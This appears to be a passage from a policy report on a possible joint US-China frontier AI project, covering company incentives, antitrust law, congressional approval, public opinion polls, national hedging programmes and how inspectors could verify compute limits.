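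A year later Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers, but not chips or data centres. Patel objected that this would deny ordinary Chinese people benefits, and that decades of trade with China had made more than a billion people better off. Amodei replied that AI would make growth easy, but political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would remain hard, so policy should focus on those two.

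He did expect some negotiation between governments once AI gave one side a large security advantage, and he wanted democracies to hold "the stronger hand" in those talks. He also hoped, more tentatively, that AI might have a "dissolving effect on authoritarian structures". China's minister of state security has warned of a very similar effect, so Beijing would be wary of letting Anthropic help train a shared model.

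Anthropic has nevertheless made one of the clearest offers to slow down. Its *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, warns that AI systems may become able to design their own successors. The company expects it would slow or pause its work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by Anthropic alone would mainly change which company was ahead. Favaro and Clark think several developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. The developers would need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated might take the lead.

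This is an offer to stop together, and each company would keep its own models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) calls Anthropic's commitment vague and notes that the company had confidentially filed for a share offering three days before publishing it. Anthropic released new models five days after publishing the commitment. That was consistent with a promise to stop only if others did, but the company's motives are harder to judge, because a warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises the product. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had already retreated from an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and it might also abandon its new offer under commercial pressure.

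### The July petition and other American companies

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the petition, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

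Mowshowitz quotes a count that puts the petition's signers at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signers are disproportionately senior. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The petition does not mention joint development.

The same day, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, published his own view that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A single project with exclusive rights is close to what he fears, although Meta's chief scientist signed the petition. Microsoft joined Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI in a July letter supporting open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) questions whether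 they meant it. Using each other's published models is a loose kind of sharing that requires neither a common laboratory nor government involvement.

The position of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is less clear. Mowshowitz found xAI "conspicuously missing" from the petition, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* lists some of its employees among the signers. A few may have signed without the company taking a position.

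### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have said much less in public about slowing down, and none of them seems to have spoken for or against a joint project with American companies. They may be waiting for their government to take a position. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant's share offering less than two weeks after Jack Ma, the founder of Ant and Alibaba, criticised them in a speech.

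Several companies have accepted common standards. Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The signers promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made their own safety promises through a Chinese industry alliance. Both sets of promises were voluntary.

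The five companies do not all want the same thing from AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A joint project that brought chips could therefore be very attractive to him. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Z.ai and Moonshot also say they are working towards AGI. Tencent talks more about putting AI into its games, advertising and messaging service, so it might prefer getting good models to helping build them.

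American blacklists would complicate any partnership with the Chinese companies Z.ai or Tencent. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List and the Pentagon listed Tencent as a Chinese military company, which Tencent disputes.

### What owners would lose

Anthropic's valuation gives an idea of how much money is at stake. Quartz reports that in late May 2026, just before filing for its share offering, the company raised $65 billion from investors who valued it at $965 billion. According to the Fudan commentary, that made it the world's most valuable AI start-up, ahead of OpenAI.

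Investors are paying mainly for future profits, which depend on Anthropic having better models to sell. Even a serious proposal for a joint project could therefore cost the owners a lot of money. If investors came to believe there was a 10 per cent chance of a project that would halve the company's value, Anthropic should lose about 5 per cent of its value, or $48 billion, which is about three quarters of what it raised in May.

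Founders, employees and earlier investors such as Google and Amazon own much of the company, so some of the researchers a joint project would most want to recruit could lose a fortune if the project went ahead.

| Arrangement | What owners would give up | What they could keep or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | Some money and a few weeks before each release | Their models, and more trust from customers |
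| Verified slowdown | Growth from new models while it lasts | Existing products and their place in the market |
| Joint laboratory beside national ones | Trade secrets and some staff | Their own models, plus access to the shared one |
| One project with exclusive rights | Their frontier models and most expected growth | Compensation, contracts or a licence to sell the results |

The companies' public positions fit this pattern well. Their leaders support the first two arrangements, which would leave the companies in business. This self-interest does not prove that the leaders are insincere, since someone who wanted to reduce the danger might also start with the least disruptive measures.

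The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have some legal room to put safety first. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. The pressure to make money is still strong, as Amodei admitted in February (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

If the US government took over a company's data centres or models, the Constitution would require it to pay "just compensation". It might owe much less, or nothing, if it only banned frontier training outside the joint project, because American courts often let the government restrict a business without paying for the loss.

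### Competition law

US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If rival developers agreed to hold back better models, customers could argue that the agreement was illegal, even if the motive was safety.

The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. Customers who sued over such commitments would have to show that the companies had agreed with each other, because similar public statements are not enough on their own. Some of the companies' staff expect legal trouble. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July petition, wrote that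 coordinating a slowdown would raise competition-law problems.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Companies face less antitrust risk when they ask the government to act, because American courts generally protect lobbying, even by competitors working together. *Pacing the Frontier* was a request of this kind. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves, which would be riskier unless a government approved the agreement.

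Two existing laws could help. One makes courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture before condemning it, and limits the damages if the partners notify the authorities in advance. The other, the Defense Production Act, protects companies that carry out certain agreements the government has approved for national defence, but it would be hard to use for a partnership with a Chinese competitor.

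The merger that Goldstein and Salib propose, for instance between OpenAI and DeepSeek, would also need to pass antitrust review in the United States and probably in China. Chinese regulators already opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, an American AI supplier, in 2024. Congress could exempt a joint project from American antitrust law, and Beijing could do the same under Chinese law. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle for companies that want to cooperate on their own, but much less of one if their governments decide to make them cooperate.

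### What companies could gain as contractors

A government that pooled frontier AI would probably still hire companies to do much of the work. According to the Fudan commentary, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. A joint project could offer similar contracts on a larger scale, with a steady income and no need to win customers. Companies that sell chips or computing power would gain most, because the project would need their products whoever owned the models. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more than those suppliers on owning better models than their competitors have.

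Contracts need not be generous to the companies. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the American bomb. It charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar and left the patents to the government. Unlike DuPont, an AI company that accepted such terms might have no other business to return to.

A model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave owners with more. One company would buy its competitors with government help, and owners would get either money for their company or a stake in a larger one. Other countries and their citizens could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. That is less than the 24.6 per cent China needs in the first case of the earlier example. It would be enough only if racing were very dangerous, as China needs 16.4 per cent at a 40 per cent race risk.

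Work for one government can also make a company less acceptable to the other. In June the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cited reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome engineers from the same company into a shared data centre.

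### Whether companies could block or bring about a joint project

The US government can quickly override a frontier company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted. Neither developer could simply refuse, but these were temporary restrictions on specific models, and taking over the companies would be far harder.

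The companies have more influence over whether a project would work. Officials could seize the weights and the computers, but they could not force researchers to do good work. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Researchers who disliked a joint project, or had lost their shares because of it, could resign. But many signers of the July petition might be glad to join a project that made AI development slower and safer.

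Owners could also fight in court, lobby Congress and warn about the stock market. A president would have to take that warning seriously, because Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated in July that about 40 per cent of the market depended on expectations about AI. The owners would have good arguments as well as money. Even MacAskill worries in the Forethought proposal that an international project could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies.

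Companies can more easily put an idea on the agenda than get it adopted. Altman has discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July petition. If the heads of the three leading American developers jointly asked for a CERN-like project, officials would find it much harder to dismiss the idea as impractical. So far the companies have used their access to ask for testing and the option of a slowdown. Some of their quarrels with White House advisers have been bitter.

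Chinese companies have less power to resist. The government halted Ant's offering, and it can also restrict what technology a company exports and where its researchers travel. If Xi decided to join a project, DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably have to take part. Their owners also have a lot to lose, since Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai are publicly traded, but they would be more likely to bargain over terms in private than to oppose Xi.

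## Congress, voters and party factions in the United States

An American president has less freedom than Xi to commit the country to a joint project. The president could sign the agreement alone but would need Congress to fund it, and the next president could probably end it without anyone else's approval.

### Treaty or executive agreement

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, so even if they all voted for a treaty, they would need 11 Republicans. In December 2010, 13 Republicans voted for New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads. But New START didn't require either country to share its weapons or designs. A treaty that gave China chips or model weights would be much harder to pass. Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University quoted by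 ABC News, thinks any formal US-China agreement on AI "may be near impossible".

Presidents can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as they do for most international commitments. They can also ask Congress to approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with a five-year limit on American and Soviet missiles.

| Route | Approval needed | Republican senators needed if all Democrats agree | How a later president could leave |
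|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators voting | 11 | By giving notice, unless Congress has forbidden it |
| Agreement approved by law | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 4 | By giving notice, though the law stays until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | None | By a decision of the president |

A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president commits the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether a cap on AI training would count, but a senator who wanted to block one would surely argue that it did.

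### Money and changes in law

Congress votes on spending every year, so it could withhold money from a joint project without formally rejecting it. The United States left the ITER fusion project in 1999 after Congress refused to keep paying, and rejoined in 2003. For 2008, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the Bush administration had requested for ITER.

A president could waive many of the existing restrictions on working with China. But banning frontier training outside the project, compensating the companies' owners and exempting the partners from competition law would almost certainly require new laws. A joint laboratory that operated alongside national ones might therefore begin on the president's authority, with private money, but MAGIC and MacAskill's project could not, because both depend on exclusive rights.

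Congress can also approve a deal but delay it with conditions. In 1985 the Reagan administration signed an agreement to let American companies sell civilian nuclear technology to China. Congress let it take effect, but required the president to certify, among other things, that China had given clear assurances that it would not help other countries get nuclear weapons. No president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998. Even a two-year delay would make a deal to share today's AI models worthless.

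### How long American commitments last

In July 2015 Barack Obama agreed with Iran, China and four other powers to limit Iran's nuclear programme, but he did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. China was a party to the deal, so its diplomats saw directly that an American president's commitment might not survive a change of president.

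Treaties can last longer. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the United States stayed in it for 31 years. But Trump withdrew from it too, after accusing Russia of cheating, and did not need a Senate vote. The Constitution does not specify how the country leaves a treaty, and in practice presidents have decided. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress approves. Congress could protect a joint project in the same way, although no court has ruled on whether such a bar is constitutional.

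Two agreements are too few to show how long such agreements typically last. A more immediate problem for Beijing is that if Trump signed a deal in the middle of 2027, a new president would take office about 18 months later.

### Factions in both parties

Disagreements about AI and China cut across party lines. The technology investors around Trump oppose most controls on developers, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, is the best known of them. Sacks wrote in August that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". That objection applies even more strongly to a single international project than to a regulator.

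Treasury secretary Bessent gave a different reason for not slowing down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If he meant that literally, a Chinese offer to pause could change his mind.

Populists in both parties are more worried about the AI companies. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the November election results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". On the right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it.

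Some populists are also China hawks. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley defended his bill to separate American and Chinese AI by arguing for "cutting China off from American ingenuity". Later that year he joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing mandatory tests for advanced AI. Hawley might well support a slowdown, but he would hardly support a laboratory shared with China. Other hawks care mainly about chips, and enough Democrats agree with them that tighter export controls would probably survive a change of majority in Congress.

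The fullest case for talks with Beijing comes from outside Congress. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted American and Chinese officials to use their September meeting to discuss slowing AI development. It argued that a shared fear of losing control of AI mattered more than trust between the two sides. It also suggested that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, which it thought could help even if only the United States did so. It limited this suggestion to safety research and said the United States had "every right to be vigilant" about Chinese attempts to get its technology. Politicians who favour talks could adopt these proposals, which do not include building AI together.

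### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). AI was only one of the reasons, along with high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, according to Newsroom America's summary of a column by the journalist Casey Newton.

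Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, likewise thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Voters did pass more than 30 measures restricting data centres, and Texas elected a governor who had promised an immediate moratorium on new ones. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Lasting moratoria would erode the American advantage in compute.

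Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. The main industry-funded campaign group, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, so members of Congress have less reason to fear it. Such a law would help in negotiations with China, though it would not create a joint project. In a September post quoted by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster demanded that Washington show its rules were "equally effective against its own companies" before asking China to accept any.

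Democrats gained more power to block measures than to pass them. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, notes that they can reject Trump's nominees and open investigations without Republican help, but would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. They also control spending, so Trump could not finance a joint project without them. Even Democrats who liked the idea might hesitate to fund an AI laboratory whose American half would answer to Trump.

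### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In the September poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought it was moving too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

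Many of the same people want their country to lead, though how many depends on the wording of the question. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 77 per cent called it at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. In a survey a month earlier by American Compass, a conservative think tank, only 54 per cent called "winning the AI race" very or somewhat important. The two surveys offered different answer scales, so the word "race" may not explain the whole gap.

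Poll answers also depend on whether people judge leadership alone or alongside other goals. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public appears to want winning the AI race to be a top national priority. But when the September pollsters listed several aims for AI policy, about eight in ten people rated human control highly important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

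Polls that make people choose between AI safety and a US lead over China come closest to testing support for the bargain in a joint project. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But accepting a risk that China catches up is much easier than agreeing to help it do so. In an earlier survey by the same company, in March 2025, most voters wanted to slow China's AI.

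American attitudes to China have softened. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) found that 57 per cent preferred "friendly cooperation and engagement" to limiting China's power. Support for cooperation is much lower for AI. When YouGov asked whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese ones, only 10 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no. For medical research, 39 per cent were in favour and 31 per cent against, so the opposition was partly to sharing AI research in particular and not only to working with China.

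| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swartz, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if US companies become less competitive? | Majority in favour |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if China may take the lead? | Majority in favour |
| American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | How important is winning the AI race? | 54% very or somewhat |
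| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,068 adult citizens | Should US companies share AI research with Chinese companies? | 10% yes, 53% no |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Kafura, July 2026 | US adults | Cooperate and engage with China, or limit the growth of its power? | 57% cooperate, 40% limit |
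| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter about right |

No pollster seems to have asked Americans about building AI jointly with China. YouGov came closest, but it asked about companies and did not mention getting anything in return. More than a third of respondents gave no clear answer, so a president who argued for a joint project could probably win some of them over.

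Verification would have to be part of that argument. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74 per cent of respondents, including two thirds of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

The 11 Republican senators needed for a treaty would have the most to fear from their own voters. Kafura found that 61 per cent of Republicans identified with Trump's MAGA movement, and that 63 per cent of those wanted to limit China's power. Most other Republicans preferred cooperation. A survey by the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, covered in EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, found that Republicans were uncomfortable with China equalling American power, so they would dislike an even split of compute.

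### What surveys show of Chinese opinion

Chinese leaders do not need voters' approval, but they would find it awkward to share important technology with a country most of their people distrust. *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), a brief based on a survey of 2,506 people in China between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 73 per cent saw the United States as a threat to national security, mainly because of Taiwan and trade. Yet respondents placed technological innovation among the two countries' greatest mutual interests, ahead of cultural exchange and education. They may have been thinking of access to American chips as much as joint research.

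People in China also seem less afraid of AI. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford University published in its 2025 AI Index, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese sample leans towards educated city dwellers, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Xi faces much less public pressure than an American president to slow AI down.

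## National AI programmes kept alongside a joint project

An American president could leave a joint project by giving notice, so China would be rash to close its own frontier programme when it joined. The United States would have little reason to trust China more than China trusted it. Each state would probably keep a national programme, open or secret, as insurance while it took part in the joint one.

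### Why states that mean well would hedge

A government may keep its own AI programme because it fears that Congress will stop paying for the joint project or that the host state will seize the data centres, even if it has no plan to betray its partner. In the earlier example, a trailing state that keeps enough chips and trained people at home has 20 points left after a betrayal instead of 10. If it puts the chance of betrayal at one in five, that insurance is worth 2 points to it. Britain had little such insurance when Congress shut it out of atomic research in 1946.

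Both countries already have much of what they would need to hedge against a joint project. The article in The Wire China found no sign in 2025 of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-style AGI project, so China's hedge might consist of DeepSeek, Alibaba and others continuing their current work. The United States could hedge in the same way, by leaving its companies alone.

A small national programme can help the two sides reach a deal, because a trailing state with something to fall back on needs less trust in its partner. A large one would weaken the joint project. Good engineers at the joint laboratory help the rival as well, so each government has a reason to send its second-best people and its older chips. Staff on loan would take home what they learned and keep quiet about their own country's latest work, so methods would flow mostly from the joint project to the national programmes.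 Goldstein and Salib's plan would also give each country its own version of the joint model. If that included the weights, a secret national team could train the model further without repeating the most expensive part of the work.

Each government would also struggle to tell whether the other was keeping a national programme as insurance or preparing to leave the joint project, since the same data centre can run models for hospitals or train a new one. If Chinese officials saw American engineers going home, they might expand their own programme, and American officials could then take that as a sign that China was about to leave.

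### How far behind a national programme would be

How threatening a national programme is as a hedge depends on how far it lags behind the joint project in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Suppose the joint project has R times the effective compute of the national programme, and both grow g-fold a year. The national programme reaches the joint project's present level after t years, when gᵗ = R, so the lag is ln R / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 10, the lag is about 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10.

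Faster progress therefore makes a national programme kept as a hedge more threatening, even if the joint project keeps its tenfold advantage, because the project's members have less time to notice the programme and respond. American officials took about two years to investigate and blacklist the Singapore company Megaspeed. To stay a full year ahead, the joint project needs g times the effective compute of any national programme, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

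Current estimates put g well above 3. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The software half of g is much less certain. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest only about 2.1-fold. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. They measure how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once others have already reached it, which is roughly the position a national programme would be in.

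The table multiplies each software estimate by five to get g.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | g | Lag if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | about 10 | 12 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 10 to 30 | 8 to 12 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 30 (5 to 250) | 8 months (5 to 17) |
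| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | 50 (10 to 250) | 7 months (5 to 12) |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 80 to 300 | 5 to 6 months |

The formula roughly fits the real gap between the two countries. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At g = 50, a seven-month lag implies that R is about 10, close to the seven- to ninefold American advantage in compute. The match may be partly luck, since no company trains a model on a whole country's chips, and Chinese developers have also learned from American models.

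If g is 50, the project could survive only if both countries hedged very little. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute and the software is equally good everywhere. If each country pooled half its chips, the American national programme would be about ten days behind the joint project and the Chinese one seven months behind. Both countries would have to pool 90 per cent of their chips to keep the American programme seven months behind. An agreement that let each side hold back the same proportion would therefore give the United States a much stronger fallback than China, even though the terms would sound fair.

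The lag is only a rough estimate. Ho thinks most estimates of software progress rest on too little data and miss much of the recent improvement from the later stages of training. Some gains also depend on scale. In one experiment Ho describes, a newer type of model was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If frontier models behave the same way, a project with ten times the chips has more than ten times the effective compute, and the national programme is further behind than the table indicates.

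A national programme could shorten the lag by starting from published weights. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run a trained model, so a state could catch up in quality and still run far fewer copies.

### A secret weapons programme and an open fusion race

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme of its own, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). It went ahead even though it had helped to write the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

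The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for nearly two decades while the Biological Weapons Convention was in force. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. Western governments learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* points out that the treaty did not provide for inspections.

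The United States had disarmed, but this did not reassure Soviet officials. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

This was a deliberate breach of a ban, which is worse than keeping a national AI programme as insurance, and germs are easier to hide than a frontier training run. But civilian cover successfully hid 50 institutes, and an AI programme would have even better cover because nearly all of its equipment has ordinary commercial uses.

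Members of the ITER fusion project openly hedge by also developing fusion at home. China runs an experimental reactor called EAST and is building a successor, and South Korea runs another, KSTAR. In the United States, the private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems had raised nearly $3 billion by 2025. Each ITER member pays part of the cost but receives all the scientific results, which its researchers can use at home. National programmes have not broken up the project, probably because no member fears that a rival's reactor would leave it defenceless.

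### Three remedies

Goldstein and Salib suggest keeping the joint laboratory ahead of all others. This would require the least work from inspectors, who could ignore any programme too small to compete. They would still need to know how good the best outside models were, including unreleased ones, which companies guard closely.

The bigger difficulty would be gaining a lead in the first place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek that began with 15 per cent would have a tenfold advantage only over programmes with 1.5 per cent or less. Google alone would be a much closer competitor. The two governments would have to direct far more chips to the merged laboratory, and their own companies would object.

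MacAskill's Forethought proposal would bar members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. That limit is about 50 times Belfield's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and the project could change it as algorithms improved. Approved developers would still have to accept oversight to ensure that their models were not learning to meaningfully automate AI research. Inspectors would therefore need to find every very large training run and understand what some of them were for.

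MacAskill's ban would be hard to enforce against the United States, because enforcement counts as a major decision and the United States could block it with its 52 per cent of the votes. A Chinese government that gave up its own frontier programme would therefore need American consent to enforce the ban against the United States.

A third approach would let each state keep a declared national programme below a limit. The limits come from proposals to halt or slow AI development, so negotiators would have to add an exception for the joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² upwards. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026)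 compares this proposal with others, two of which would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, and require a licence from 10²⁵.

A low limit keeps national programmes weak but requires inspectors to look for very small clusters. A high limit is easier to check and leaves each state with a stronger programme to fall back on. Scher and colleagues also propose a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. A joint project would need one too, because otherwise a member could improve the shared model in its own national programme without breaking the rules.

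Declared programmes seem the most promising of these remedies for a deal between the United States and China. States that are allowed to keep some AI capacity openly as insurance have less reason to hide it, and each would know roughly how much the other had.

### How well inspectors could monitor compute

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

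Inspectors could also learn a lot from a declared data centre's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal training disguised as the ordinary running of a finished model. Metering caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but training an equally good model that way took 93 per cent more compute.

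More precise tools are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

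Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, mainly because the cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. In one test they cite, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, about the power such a site needs, but missed all four smaller ones. If a state actively concealed its work, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a reactor like those on aircraft carriers might supply that power secretly.

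The next table shows how long a training run would take at such a site if each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

| Size of training run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be hard to break in secret today without a very large site. But if software improves tenfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now will need only 10²⁶ a year from now, and the smaller site could train it in ten months. The limit would have to fall about as fast as algorithms improved, and each cut would make violations harder to find.

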